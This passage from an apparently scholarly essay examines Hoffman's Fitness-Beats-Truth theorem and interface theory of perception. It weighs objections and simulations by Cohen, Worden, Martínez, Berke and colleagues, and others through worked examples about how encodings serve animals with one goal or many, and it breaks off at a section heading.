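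An organism could follow Fitness-only without any knowledge of world states. Selection could build in a number for each percept, 6.8 for $x$ and 5 for $y$, and the animal would choose the territory with the larger number. Successful choice therefore doesn't always require a model of the world. But this doesn't support the conclusion that selection works against such models, because an animal that had one and used it properly would choose the same territory.

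The built-in numbers are also correct for only one set of payoffs. Prakash and colleagues say that the theorem covers payoffs that change over time, because at any moment both strategies face the same payoff function. But the model assumes that the organism has that function without having to learn it. If the three states under $x$ became worth 10, 2 and 2, an agent with the posterior could work out the new average, 5.2, once it knew those payoffs. An agent with only the stored number would have to learn or inherit a replacement.

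The philosopher Jonathan Cohen objects to the simulations on other grounds, which apply equally to the theorem. He argues on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019) that a strategy that represents payoffs accurately beats one that represents resources accurately, so the simulations are no evidence that selection favours strategies that avoid accurate representation.

In a follow-up post on Leiter Reports, *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019), Hoffman answers that payoffs are not features of an objective world, because they cease to exist if the organism does. He adds that perceptions are only good enough to beat the competition and do not represent payoffs accurately. Cohen replies that having a hand also depends on the organism, yet people can still perceive their hands accurately.

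Cohen's argument is stronger on the theorem itself, because the winning strategy computes the average payoff exactly rather than merely approximating it well enough. But his point does not settle whether perception is accurate about the world apart from the organism. Two lakes with equal payoffs may differ in depth, and an animal can represent their payoffs perfectly without registering that difference.

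### Unequal stakes and the smoke detector

The gap between Truth and Fitness-only can be large when an unlikely state carries very high stakes. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse's *smoke-detector principle* describes such cases. A good smoke detector gives many false alarms, because a false alarm over burnt toast is only a nuisance while a missed fire can kill people. Selection can likewise favour defences such as fear or flight that usually prove unnecessary.

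Physics World's *reality check* connects the theorem to a similar example from Hoffman's book. Someone who sees a long, winding object in the grass does best to react as if it were a poisonous snake, even though it may be a hosepipe.

Suppose the object is a hosepipe with probability 0.95 and a snake with probability 0.05. Jumping away reduces fitness by 1, and failing to jump away from a snake reduces it by 100. Staying put therefore reduces fitness by 5 on average, so jumping is better. If jumping reduces fitness by $c$ and ignoring a snake reduces it by $L$, jumping is better whenever the probability of a snake is above $c/L$, which is 1% here. The Truth strategy would conclude that the object is a hosepipe and stay put.

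If the person has an antidote that reduces the harm of a bite to 10, the threshold rises to 10% and the person should stay. The object looks the same and the probability of a snake is still 5%, but the best response changes because a bite would do less harm. A person can therefore jump without seeing a snake or believing that one is there. The example shows that acting on the most likely possibility can be dangerous, which is a weaker claim than that accurate perception is dangerous.

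Unequal stakes could affect the encoding of a simpler animal. If it had only two percepts, each triggering a fixed response, selection might favour an encoding in which many hosepipes produce the same percept as snakes. The theorem cannot show this, because its encoding never changes.

### Worden's objection from spatial vision

Robert Worden accepts that the best strategy maximises expected fitness, but denies that this makes spatial vision inaccurate. In a draft paper, *Three-Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024), he argues that the theorem covers only simple choices of action, for which "fitness does not need truth". Each animal in the game picks one territory. A choice between two territories carries at most one bit of information, and an animal can use a short cut to make it without any model of the world.

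Controlling a body is much more demanding. An animal that walks, grasps, throws or dodges must choose long sequences of muscular forces that all depend on where things are. Worden argues that such choices need an internal model that obeys the same constraints as real space, so that straight lines in the world are nearly straight in the model.

He has written a program that computes the best such model from limited sense data. A simulated bee can tell roughly which direction an object is in, but not how far away it is. As the bee moves, each new line of sight narrows the object's possible positions. The program assumes that most objects stay still while the bee moves. A simpler version, which stores only the latest estimate for each object, is nearly as accurate if memory is precise. Small memory errors make this version much less accurate and make other moving things harder to detect.

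Worden is right about the limits of the theorem, which gives each state a single payoff and leaves out the actions needed to earn it. It therefore cannot represent an animal reaching for food that could be at any of 1,000 points in a 10 × 10 × 10 grid, where each point calls for a different movement. The animal needs about 10 bits to choose correctly, and merging any two points will sometimes make it miss, so even an encoding tuned entirely to payoff would have to keep every position distinct.

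His positive claim has less support. The program shows how accurate a spatial model could be, but it doesn't simulate competition between animals with accurate models and animals with distorted ones. He gives three reasons to think that real animals come close to the best model. Even tiny insects land skilfully on uneven surfaces, a species with a better model would drive its rivals to extinction, and animals would not evolve precise senses without making the best use of them. The second reason assumes that a more accurate model makes an animal fitter, which is the point in dispute.

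Skilled movement also requires less than Worden claims. A distorted map of space can guide a limb perfectly if it keeps positions distinct and the readout corrects for the distortion, as the gardener's chart corrects for the miswired dial. Worden writes that all known neural encodings of space are highly distorted, which leads him to suspect that the brain stores space in some kind of wave. He offers only indirect anatomical evidence for this. A more ordinary explanation is that the rest of the brain can use the distorted encodings as they are. An undistorted map may still be easier to use, since one simple rule can then serve for many movements, but this advantage concerns the readout and would need to be tested separately.

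Worden also accepts that interface theory applies to much of perception. He places visual categories on a spectrum, from those that depend on physical properties, such as whether an object is moving, to those that an animal can recognise from a pattern, such as whether to try to mate with something brown and shiny. At the pattern end, he says, short cuts such as the jewel beetle's can persist indefinitely if mistakes are rare or harmless enough.

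## Whether payoffs preserve the order and structure of the world

The Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem compares two ways of acting on one encoding, so it cannot show which encodings selection favours. In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020) address that question by examining payoffs. They reason that selection favours perceptions that preserve some structure in the world, such as the order of amounts from least to most, only if payoffs preserve it too. They argue that, for four kinds of structure, the share of possible payoff functions that preserve it tends to zero as the numbers of states and payoff values grow. They conclude that perception of these structures is almost surely not veridical.

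A structure-preserving map, or homomorphism, may change all the values as long as it keeps the relations among them. For example, the perceived loudness of a 3,000-hertz tone grows as the 0.67 power of the sound's pressure amplitude. Doubling the amplitude makes the tone only about 1.6 times as loud, but loudness still rises with amplitude, so the map preserves order.

To show why payoffs matter, Prakash and colleagues imagine a creature that eats a resource called "stuph" and sees only light and dark grey. If more stuph is always better, the creature does well to see large amounts as light grey. If medium amounts are best, it does better to see only those as light grey, for the same reason as in the can-gathering example.

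They argue that payoffs commonly peak in the middle because bodies must keep many quantities within limits. Their main example is oxygen, which they say sustains human life only at levels between 19.5% and 23.5%. That range is far too narrow, since hospital patients often breathe much higher concentrations, but too little or too much oxygen can kill.

### Counting the payoffs that keep order

If a quantity has $n$ states, ordered from least to most, and each state can have any of $m$ payoff values, there are $m^n$ possible payoff functions. A function preserves order if the payoff never falls as the quantity rises.

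To count these functions, write the $n$ states in a row and place $m-1$ bars among them. States before the first bar get the lowest payoff, states between the first and second bars get the next lowest, and so on. Every arrangement of states and bars gives one order-preserving function, so their number is

$$\binom{n+m-1}{n}$$

With three states and three payoffs, 10 of the 27 possible functions preserve order. Payoffs of 1, 2 and 2 qualify, for example, but payoffs of 1, 3 and 2 do not. With ten states and ten payoffs, only 92,378 of the ten billion functions qualify, or about one in 108,000. Adding an eleventh state would multiply the total by 10 but the number that preserve order by only 1.8, so the share keeps shrinking as states are added.

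The published theorem uses a slightly different count. It includes functions that never rise, because these preserve the order in reverse. It leaves out functions that never reach the highest payoff, since no strategy could then earn it. For ten states and ten payoffs, its formula gives 97,240 functions out of about 6.5 billion, or about one in 67,000.

### Rearrangements, rotations and events

The next two theorems concern symmetry. A *permutation group* contains all the ways of rearranging a set of objects. Payoffs preserve this structure if every rearrangement of the states corresponds to some rearrangement of the payoffs. With five or more states and equally many payoff values, a function qualifies only if it gives every state the same payoff or every state a different one. If the payoffs are all different, the function qualifies even if it completely scrambles the order of the states.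 For ten states, the functions that qualify make up about 0.06% of those that reach the highest payoff.

A *cyclic group* describes steps that eventually return to the start, such as turns of 30 degrees through 12 compass directions. To preserve this structure, a payoff function must raise the payoff by the same number of levels at each turn, wrapping round from the highest level to the lowest. The number of such functions is the greatest common divisor of the number of states and the number of payoff levels. With 12 directions and 12 payoff levels, 12 of the nearly nine trillion possible functions preserve the structure. With 11 payoff levels, only one does, and it gives every direction the same payoff.

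Reproductive success does not wrap around as directions do, so a poor match between directions and payoffs is unsurprising. An animal can still need to know its direction despite the mismatch. A pigeon that wants to face home needs a different turn for each of the 12 directions it might be facing. Any one turn has a high payoff for one direction and a low payoff for the other eleven, but the pigeon must tell all twelve apart to choose the right turn.

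The fourth theorem concerns *measurable spaces*, which list the events that can have probabilities. Suppose someone tosses two coins, and the list includes only events that depend on the first coin alone. A payoff that is high whenever the first coin lands heads preserves this structure. A payoff that is high only for two heads does not, because "two heads" isn't on the list. With two payoff values, 4 of the 16 possible payoff functions preserve the structure.

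Here a payoff function can fail to preserve the structure by distinguishing states that the listed events do not separate. If every state counts as a separate event, all payoff functions preserve the structure, and the theorem excludes that case. With a fixed number of payoff values, the share of payoff functions that preserve the structure tends to zero as the number of states grows. If there are as many payoff values as states, the paper's upper bound on that share can tend to 0.58 instead, as noted in its appendix.

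### Whether all payoff functions are equally likely

Each theorem gives the share of possible payoff functions that preserve a particular structure. That share is the probability that a real payoff function preserves the structure only if all functions are equally likely. Hoffman and his co-authors had already assumed equal likelihood in 2015, when they wrote that monotonic functions, which only rise or only fall, have "measure zero" among possible payoffs. This means that a random draw would almost never produce one.

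A blog post defending the perceptual psychologist James Gibson, *the interface theory of perception view* (2015), argues that the early simulations were "rigged against truth" because they used a payoff that rose and fell as a resource steadily increased, and the researchers merely asserted that real payoffs behave this way. The post calls the argument from bodily limits a little more useful, but criticises it for treating perception as if it registered only amounts of things.

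Prakash and colleagues defend equal weights as "the canonical unbiased measure on finite sets of payoff functions". They write that anyone who prefers other weights must explain why the logic of natural selection requires those weights, and they believe nobody can.

But equal weights are a strong assumption about the world. They imply that knowing the payoff at one temperature doesn't help predict the payoff a tenth of a degree away. With ten payoff levels, neighbouring states would differ by 3.3 levels on average, the same as states at opposite ends of the scale. Real payoffs usually vary smoothly with physical quantities, because slightly warmer water or a slightly larger meal usually has only a slightly different effect on a body. Abrupt changes do occur, such as at the freezing point of water, but they are far less common than equal weights imply.

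The authors' own examples are also rare when all payoff functions are weighted equally. The payoff from oxygen, for example, rises to a peak and then falls. Of the ten billion functions from ten states to ten payoffs, fewer than eight million, or 0.08%, have a single peak, even counting those that only rise or only fall. Most of the others go up and down repeatedly.

The limit is misleading for physical quantities because adding states often means dividing the same range more finely, as when temperature is measured in tenths of a degree instead of whole degrees. A payoff that rises across the whole range still rises after this division. The share of order-preserving functions falls to zero because the count treats each new slice's payoff as unrelated to the others.

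A similar problem arises in optimisation, where the "no free lunch" theorems state that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* notes that this assumes all problems are equally likely and calls unequal probabilities "much more realistic". The comparison is only an analogy, since the theorems concern search rather than perception, but it shows that equal weights need a justification too.

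But smoothness alone does not make payoffs preserve order. Suppose each step up a scale is equally likely to raise the payoff by one level, lower it by one level or leave it unchanged. Across ten states, about 5% of payoff functions never reverse direction, some 2,800 times the share when all payoff functions are weighted equally. Across thirty states, only about one in 64,000 does. The critics are right that the theorem's numbers reveal little about real payoffs, but Prakash and colleagues can do without those numbers, because oxygen, ultraviolet light and blood glucose are enough to show that many payoffs fail to preserve order.

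Another possible objection is that many payoffs come close to preserving order, so perception should too. Prakash and colleagues reply that such payoffs also come close to preserving countless structures that do not exist in the world. This reply is weak when those structures are other orders. If five states in ascending order have payoffs of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4, the payoffs match the true order for nine of the ten pairs. They match another order perfectly, but it differs from the true one only in swapping the last two states, so a perception tuned to it would still be nearly right.

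### Scrambling order without merging states

An organism tuned to payoffs may still need to distinguish every state, even if the payoffs scramble the states' order. Suppose that temperatures of 0, 10, 20 and 30 degrees have payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 2. These payoffs scramble the order of the temperatures, as the miswired dial did. But no two temperatures have the same payoff, so an interface encoding that groups states by payoff merges none of them and is also fully veridical.

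The 27 functions from three states to three payoffs show how little preserving order has to do with avoiding ties.

| Payoff as the quantity rises | No ties | Some ties |
|---|---|---|
| Never falls | 1 | 9 |
| Falls at least once and never rises | 1 | 6 |
| Both rises and falls | 4 | 6 |

Nine of the ten functions that never fall give at least two states the same payoff. Three of those nine give every state the same payoff. They count as preserving order because they never fall, but an organism tuned to them could ignore the quantity.

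The premise that all payoff functions are equally likely even supports full veridicality if payoffs can take many values. With ten states and a thousand possible payoffs, only about one function in 3.5 million preserves ascending order, but about 96% give every state a different payoff. Under those functions, an organism that needed to know its payoff exactly would have to tell all ten states apart.

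Selection on this payoff neither favours nor opposes percepts that keep the order of the states, because percept labels are arbitrary when the readout is unrestricted.

With very few percepts, selection can work against order, as it does for the creature with two shades of grey. With a third shade, the creature could preserve order by seeing small amounts as dark grey, medium amounts as mid-grey and large amounts as light grey, and feed wherever it saw mid-grey. In the can-gathering example, grouping the cans as 0–2, 3–7 and 8–10 preserves order and earns an average of 6.02, the same as separating 3–7 from everything else. Preserving order takes one extra percept in both examples, so whether selection favours the ordered encoding depends on how much that percept reduces fitness.

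Human perception seems to preserve the order of many physical quantities. Power laws like the one for loudness also describe brightness, warmth, heaviness and visual length. Prakash and colleagues answer that physical measurements are themselves products of human perception and concepts, so these laws may relate one kind of perception to another rather than to the world. If so, the same doubt applies to their evidence about payoffs, since oxygen levels and blood glucose are also physical measurements.

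### When signals pay only in combination

The structure theorems, like the Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem, give each world state a single payoff, but an animal's sense of smell may register only part of that state. In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019), Martínez builds a family of counterexamples to interface theory from this mismatch. He mentions the philosopher Cailin O'Connor's 2014 objection that it is "unwarranted" to assume little relation between payoffs and the world's structure, but accepts for the sake of argument that payoffs typically both rise and fall.

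In his basic model, an animal compares three resources by a single cue, such as colour, whose value runs from 0 to 1. Its encoding sorts these values into four percepts, and the animal takes the resource with the highest-ranked percept. As in the earlier simulations, the best interface encoding beats the best order-preserving one, by 0.67 to 0.48, when payoff follows a bell curve peaking at 0.5.

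Martínez then adds a second source of information, bark colour, which some bark beetles use along with odour to choose trees. In his model, the best odour value is 0.2 on dark bark and 0.8 on light bark, and payoff falls around each peak in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15. The two bark colours are equally common. The beetle's sense of smell has no access to bark colour, but the part of the beetle that chooses the tree can receive this information from sight.

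| How the beetle chooses | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.34 |
| By an odour encoding that follows the light-bark curve | 0.40 |
| By an odour encoding that follows both curves at once | 0.44 |
| By four consecutive bands of odour, combined with bark colour | 0.66 |

The beetle in the last row takes the lowest band available on dark bark and the highest on light bark. The encoding that follows both curves gives the same percept to odours near 0.2 and near 0.8, so the beetle cannot tell a good tree from a bad one even if it knows the bark colour. Consecutive bands give these odours different percepts, and they do better than interface encodings once the two peaks are more than about 0.15 apart. When the peaks are closer, an interface encoding does better because odour alone nearly determines which tree is best.

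The comparison is not entirely fair. The beetle that follows only the light-bark curve ignores bark colour when it chooses, so part of its deficit comes from its readout. It could score higher on dark bark by preferring percepts far from the light-bark peak. Knowing the colour would not help the beetle whose encoding follows both curves, because its percepts cover mirror-image bands and the best choice is the same for both colours.

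Information theorists call signals *synergistic* when they reveal more together than separately. In an extreme case from the four-state world of Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues, the task is to say whether the two bits of a state differ. Knowing either bit alone gives a score of 50%, no better than guessing, while knowing both gives 100%. If separate senses detect the two bits, neither can sort its inputs by payoff, because each value of its bit is good half the time. Each sense is useful only if it passes on whether its bit is 0 or 1.

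This example and the beetle model both require distinctions but no particular order. Martínez calls an encoding truth-preserving if *some* ranking of its percepts matches the order of the cue. The miswired dial meets that standard because its readings can be ranked 3, 1, 4, 2. His result is therefore about which odours share a percept, and a beetle with scrambled labels and a matching readout would score the same 0.66.

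The biological evidence is also weaker than the model, which requires an animal for which the best odour changes with bark colour. Martínez says that real beetles accept a tree if it has the right odour and dark bark, and otherwise move on. Under that rule, light-barked trees are worthless whatever their odour, so an odour encoding tuned only to dark-barked trees would lose no payoff.

Hoffman commented on a draft of Martínez's paper, but *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, published a year later, does not discuss it. Interface theorists could reply by using Martínez's observation that his two payoff curves are equivalent to a single payoff function over pairs of odour and bark colour. A single sense that registered both could group these pairs by payoff, and with four percepts it would do at least as well as the beetle with consecutive bands. The counterexample therefore depends on smell encoding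 odours without information about the bark colour that determines their value.

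## One fixed encoding serving many goals

Martínez's beetle ranks the same odours differently on dark and light bark. Rankings can also change with the goal, since a pool that is good for laying eggs may be a poor place to feed. The Fitness-Beats-Truth and structure theorems assign each world state a single payoff, so they do not cover an encoding that has to serve several goals.

Hoffman and Singh (2012) wrote in *Computational evolutionary perception* that, as animals evolve more kinds of action, evolution can either add a separate set of percepts for each kind or let one set serve several. They thought that separate sets would eventually become too numerous, and that one set for everything was extremely unlikely. They expected a few sets, each serving actions with similar payoffs.

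They then asked whether a shared set of percepts would become more truthful as it served more payoff functions, and suspected that it usually would not. They compared such a set to a regression line, which passes as close as possible to all the data points. The shared set would be the best compromise among the payoff functions, but they saw "no principled reason" why that compromise should also reveal the most about the world. They left the question open, pending detailed models.

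The answer depends on how one measures truth. Hoffman and Singh measure it by the information that percepts carry about the world. In their example, a resource varies from 0 to 100, and payoff peaks at 25 and 75. If four percepts divide the quantity into equal bands, every band has the same average payoff, so the percepts are useless for choosing. Four percepts that group quantities by payoff are useful for choosing, but the best estimate of the quantity is 50 whichever percept occurs. If these four percepts are equally common, they carry two bits about the quantity, as much as the four bands do, although Hoffman and Singh conclude that they carry little information about the truth.

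On this measure, their conjecture is trivially true. When the number of percepts is fixed and all are equally common, adding goals cannot increase the information the percepts carry, although it can still change which states share a percept.

### Too much or too little

A 2015 commentary by the vision scientist Barton Anderson, which Dalla Riva summarises, gives one reason to expect such a change. Animals must adjust their behaviour during their lives to keep quantities such as salt within limits. An animal whose percepts track only payoff can tell that its salt level is wrong, but not whether it needs more salt or less.

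Suppose salt levels run from 0 to 10 and have the same payoffs as the cans in the earlier example, so level 5 is worth 10 points, levels 3 and 7 are worth 6 each, and levels 1 and 9 are worth 1 each. Eating salt raises the level by two and drinking water lowers it by two. An animal at level 3 should eat salt and an animal at level 7 should drink, because each then reaches level 5 and gets 10 points.

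If levels 3 and 7 share a percept and are equally likely, the animal can't tell whether to eat salt or drink. Eating salt takes it to level 5 half the time and to level 9 the other half, for an average of 5.5 points. Drinking has the same average. Doing nothing is better, at 6 points, but that is still 4 fewer than the 10 the animal could get if it could tell the two levels apart.

An interface theorist can reply that payoffs, as Hoffman and Singh define them, depend on the type of action as well as the state of the world. If eating salt is worth 10 points at level 3 and 1 at level 7, and drinking is worth the reverse, an encoding that groups levels by these payoffs would never merge 3 with 7. In the terms used here, eating and drinking are two tasks, and levels 3 and 7 are a separated pair.

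The reply works, but it changes the encoding that interface theory predicts. The animal now needs one percept for levels 0 to 3, where it should eat, another for levels 4 to 6, where it should wait, and a third for levels 7 to 10, where it should drink. These bands are consecutive, so the encoding preserves order. It also lets the animal choose the best single action at every level, so knowing the exact level would not improve that choice.

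Anderson's conclusion that the percept must rise and fall with the resource is also too strong, because the three percepts would work equally well with scrambled labels. Perceiving the right direction helps but isn't necessary, since an animal that perceives only payoff can find it by trial and error if it remembers whether its last action helped. Over three moves from level 3 or 7, an animal that can tell the levels apart gets 30 points, one that guesses and then corrects itself averages 23.5, and one that does nothing gets 18.

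Averaging the two tasks would hide the problem, because the average payoff for eating and drinking is 5.5 points at both level 3 and level 7. Berke and colleagues make this point about goals in general. An animal has to act on the payoff that applies at the moment, and an average of all its payoff functions does not contain that information, so it would not help an interface theorist to say that perception is tuned to the average.

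### A frog with three goals

Berke and colleagues give their frog a second goal. Besides laying eggs in moderately salty pools, it eats fly larvae, which are most nutritious in fresh water. An encoding tuned to egg-laying merges fresh pools with very salty ones, so it doesn't help the frog much in finding the most nutritious larvae.

A third goal makes the conflict easier to measure. Suppose salinity runs from 0 to 10, all levels are equally likely, and the frog compares two pools and takes one. The payoffs for eggs are the same as the can payoffs and peak at level 5. The payoffs for food follow the same curve centred on level 2, and those for shelter from predators follow it centred on level 8. The frog knows its current goal and makes the best choice its percepts allow. The table gives its average payoff.

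| What the frog distinguishes | Eggs | Food | Shelter | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.36 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.12 |
| 3–7 from all other levels | 6.02 | 4.09 | 4.09 | 4.73 |
| 1–5 from all other levels | 5.02 | 5.55 | 5.45 | 5.34 |
| 0–5 from 6–10 | 4.62 | 5.73 | 5.82 | 5.39 |
| Every level | 6.40 | 6.15 | 6.15 | 6.23 |

Of the two-percept encodings shown, the one tuned to eggs is best for eggs but hardly better than a blind choice for the other goals. The encoding that separates low from high salinity is mediocre for eggs but good for food and shelter, so its average across the goals is higher. All three two-percept encodings carry the same amount of information.

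The result depends on how often each goal matters. If more than about 55% of the frog's choices concern eggs, and the rest are divided equally between food and shelter, the egg-tuned encoding beats the low–high split. The third encoding in the table comes within 1% of the low–high split although it doesn't preserve order. With only a few goals, a small change in their weights or payoffs could reverse a ranking this close.

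### Evolution under many goals

Berke and colleagues adapted Mark's can-gathering simulation to test the effect of having many goals. As before, each agent's encoding assigns red or green to each of 11 ordered world states. Each simulation starts with 1,000 agents with random encodings.

In each generation, all agents face the same 100 rounds. Each round offers between 2 and 11 of the states and has one payoff function, drawn at random from the set used in that simulation. The agent knows this function, works out whether red or green states have the higher average payoff, and takes a state of that colour. It can therefore respond differently to the same colour when its goal changes, but it cannot change which states look red.

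The payoff functions are smooth curves from the beta family, each specified by the position and sharpness of its peak. Berke and colleagues drew the peak positions evenly along the scale and discarded any function that only rose or only fell, because a payoff-tuned encoding would preserve order under such a function anyway.

Agents reproduce in proportion to their total payoff. Each offspring copies its parent's encoding, but each of the 11 colours has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching. Berke and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each of nine set sizes, from one payoff function to 2,000.

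An encoding counts as veridical here if all its red states lie on one side of all its green states. With one payoff function, the most common encoding at the end of the run was veridical in 8% of simulations, usually because the best states happened to lie towards one end of the scale. This share rose to 12% with five functions, had passed 50% by 200, and reached 97% with 2,000.

In the runs with 2,000 functions, 82% of all final agents divided the scale as evenly as possible, into five states and six. Another 2% had a single boundary elsewhere. A further 11% had encodings that were veridical except for one state at the end of the scale. The frog's third encoding, which separates levels 1 to 5 from the rest, has this form. Its disadvantage is small, which suggests why such encodings survive.

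A second set of simulations, with only two payoff functions each, suggests that the variety of goals matters more than their number, so real animals may not need hundreds of goals to evolve a veridical encoding. Berke and colleagues measured how much the areas under the two payoff curves overlapped. When the overlap was above 99%, about 90% of the simulations ended with an encoding that did not preserve order. When it was about 50%, 91% ended with a veridical encoding, and when it was about 10%, all of them did.

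The large numbers of functions in the main simulations are also misleading. An agent lives for 100 rounds, so it can meet at most 100 functions, whether the simulation has 100 or 2,000. The main effect of having more functions is probably to spread the lineage's goals more evenly along the scale. A small random set is often lopsided, and selection can tune an encoding to the set's peculiarities.

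Berke and colleagues argue that their design was biased against veridical encodings, since about 99% of possible encodings are not veridical and most mutations produce a non-veridical one. They mistakenly count 24 veridical encodings, though this does not affect the argument. Ten places for the boundary and two ways to colour the sides give 20, or 22 with the two single-colour encodings.

The assumption that payoff functions are smooth also favours the result of Berke and colleagues. Smooth functions give neighbouring states similar payoffs, so it makes sense to use two percepts to divide the scale into two bands. Berke and colleagues accept this condition, and say that perceiving the scale would be useless if payoffs had no connection with position on it. That goes too far for a single goal, because an encoding could still group the good states together wherever they lay. With many unrelated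 goals, though, no grouping would have an advantage over another of the same size, and encodings would not evolve to preserve the scale's order. The structure theorems assume payoffs of this unrelated kind.

### Two percepts for eleven states

"Veridical" has a limited meaning in these simulations, because an agent with only two percepts must merge most states. The encoding that usually wins separates only one of the ten pairs of neighbouring states, while the interface encoding for a payoff that peaks in the middle separates two. Both encodings separate 30 of the 55 possible pairs of states, the most that any two-percept encoding can. Selection for many goals therefore made the agents' encodings more orderly but not finer.

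This order also means only that each colour covers a single unbroken band of states. The colours themselves have no order, and half of the winning agents see the low states as green while the other half see them as red.

These results contradict Hoffman and Singh's conjecture if truth means preserving order. But they support a narrower conclusion than Berke and colleagues' claim that humans "perceive the world as it is, after all", because an animal with very few percepts could have hundreds of varied goals and still merge most of the states it encounters. Dalla Riva later used a mathematical proof to address whether more goals also favour finer encodings when capacity allows them.

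Berke and colleagues limit their conclusion to animals with many goals. They suggest that a dung beetle may have only one use for its ball of dung, and that interface theory may describe its perception well. They also accept that the winning encodings are still interfaces in one sense, because selection favoured them entirely for their payoffs. On their account, accurate perception and interface perception coincide when goals are varied enough.

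### Goals that change between generations

A lineage can also face several payoff functions one after another. In *Evolutionary Dynamics and Accurate Perception. Critical Realism as an Empirically Testable Hypothesis* (2021), Angelucci, Fano and colleagues argue that the simulations of Mark and colleagues neglect such changes. In Angelucci, Fano and colleagues' own models, information that seems useless now raises fitness, up to a point, because it may become useful later. They also claim that when two organisms use the same number of bits, environmental change generally favours the one whose percepts track reality over the one whose percepts track payoff.

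The frog example shows how this could happen. Suppose egg-laying is the frog's only goal, but the best salinity moves from level 5 to level 8. A frog that distinguishes levels 3 to 7 from the rest drops from 6.02 points to 4.09, close to what it would score by choosing blindly. A frog that distinguishes levels 0 to 5 from 6 to 10 rises from 4.62 to 5.82. If the best level keeps switching between 5 and 8, the second frog's lineage wins in the long run as long as the best level is 8 in more than about 43% of generations.

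These figures assume that each frog learns the new payoffs and changes its preference to match. If both keep their old preferences, the frog with the low–high split still chooses low salinity and averages 2.18, while the egg-tuned frog averages 3.91. Environmental change can therefore favour the interface encoding when animals inherit their responses and cannot revise them. The speed of change also matters, because selection has time to tune the encoding to a peak that stays in one place for thousands of generations.

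Angelucci and colleagues conclude that evolution would favour a "partially realistic" representation. They define accuracy by the distance between two sets of probabilities, one for the states of the world and one for the percepts. This distance runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for a complete mismatch, and a strategy counts as realist if its distance is 0.5 or less. The cut-off is arbitrary, and an encoding can meet it while merging many states. They also say that a realist strategy needs some normal cases in which the distance is almost 1, but they presumably mean almost 0, since 1 is a complete mismatch on their scale.

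Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues cite this work on environmental change together with a 2026 article by Mattes in *Biological Theory*, "The case against *The case against reality*", which uses Berke and colleagues' published code and data. They point out that a fixed mixture of tasks is a poor model of a changing environment because it leaves out the order in which the tasks arrive. In the frog's case, that order determines whether learning or selection has time to catch up.

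### Whether perception changes with the goal

Berke and colleagues, like Dalla Riva, assume that an animal's goal cannot change its encoding. Philosophers and psychologists call this assumption *cognitive impenetrability*, and Dalla Riva takes it from a 1999 paper by the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. The goal can still change the readout, so an animal may treat the same percept differently when it is hungry and when it is frightened.

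Visual illusions are the most familiar evidence for the premise that one fixed encoding serves many goals. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to someone who has just measured them. So knowing a fact need not change how something looks. But the premise is about goals, and learning that the lines are equal changes a person's beliefs and may leave their goals unchanged.

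Experiments on goals and bodily states are more relevant. Researchers have reported hundreds of cases in which such states seem to alter perception. In one, people wearing heavy backpacks judged hills to be steeper. Durgin and colleagues found in 2009 that this effect vanished when people were given another explanation for the backpack, so it may have come from participants guessing what the experimenters wanted.

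Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl argued in a 2016 review that a few experimental errors can explain the whole literature reporting that goals alter perception. Some experimenters confuse what people see with what they remember or judge, and others overlook simple visual differences between the stimuli they compare. Scholl also co-wrote the simulation paper, which calls the issue still "deeply controversial" and makes its conclusion conditional. If goals cannot alter perception, interface theorists cannot appeal to a different interface for each goal.

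Attention is the hardest case for the premise that one fixed encoding serves many goals. Goals direct attention, as Berke and colleagues accept, and neurons in early visual areas often respond more strongly to a stimulus when an animal attends to it. If unattended differences become weaker but are still detectable, the same encoding still serves every goal, but if they become undetectable, the encoding has in effect changed with the goal. A change in the strength of a neural response does not show which of these happens, so an experiment would have to test which distinctions an animal can still make while it pursues a different goal.

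Other changes in perception have little to do with the current goal. By moonlight, human eyes merge colours that they separate by day, whatever the person is trying to do. Learning is another example. Burnston (2021) traces a long dispute over whether learning lets knowledge affect perception, and cites the philosopher Paul Churchland's 1988 argument that the more changeable perceptual systems are, the more likely knowledge is to shape them. The speed of the change matters for the simulations. A wine taster's palate may improve over years, but at any moment the taster has one palate for every purpose. Slow learning would fit the encoding to an individual's own mixture of goals, but those goals would still conflict.

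### A new encoding for each goal

If an animal could freely change its encoding with its goal, the case for interface encodings would return. Let $V_t(p)$ be the best payoff that encoding $p$ allows on goal $t$, and let $\mu_t$ be the weight of that goal. Then

$$\max_p \sum_t \mu_t V_t(p)\;\le\;\sum_t \mu_t \max_p V_t(p)$$

The left side is the best that one fixed encoding can do. On the right, the animal uses the best encoding for each goal separately, so each goal becomes a single-goal problem like those in the early simulations. A frog with two percepts at a time could separate levels 3 to 7 from the rest when laying eggs, 0 to 4 from the rest when feeding, and 6 to 10 from the rest when hiding. It would average 5.88 points, compared with 5.39 for the low–high split.

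Hoffman and Singh propose a separate set of percepts for each kind of action, which would mean having several encodings at once rather than switching between them. If the frog's three encodings operate together, their combined output separates five consecutive bands of salinity: 0–2, 3–4, 5, 6–7 and 8–10. Although each encoding is tuned to a single payoff, together they preserve order and make finer distinctions than any one does alone. Berke and colleagues overlook this when they say that an animal with more perceptual dimensions than tasks could specialise each dimension and end up with an interface system.

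The interface result therefore holds again only if the frog loses the distinctions its current goal does not need. Losing them would be a handicap whenever its goal changed unexpectedly. A frog that has registered a pool only as "bad for eggs" cannot tell whether the water was fresh or very salty. If a predator appears, the frog has to look again to learn whether the pool offers shelter, whereas a frog that uses the low–high split can act on what it has already seen.

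## What an encoding loses by merging states that tasks distinguish

An animal that uses one fixed encoding for all its goals loses relevant information whenever two states share a percept but differ in value for one of those goals. Berke and colleagues' simulations could not show how many such distinctions selection would preserve, because their agents had only two percepts. In *Between Interface and Truth*, a March 2026 preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, Dalla Riva derives which distinctions such an animal needs.

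The core of the theory identifies the encodings with the lowest loss, whether or not evolution could reach them. It assumes the encoding stays the same across tasks, and the animal knows which task it faces and uses the best readout for it. The loss is the Bayes risk averaged over the task ecology, so frequent and important tasks count for more.

### Task distance

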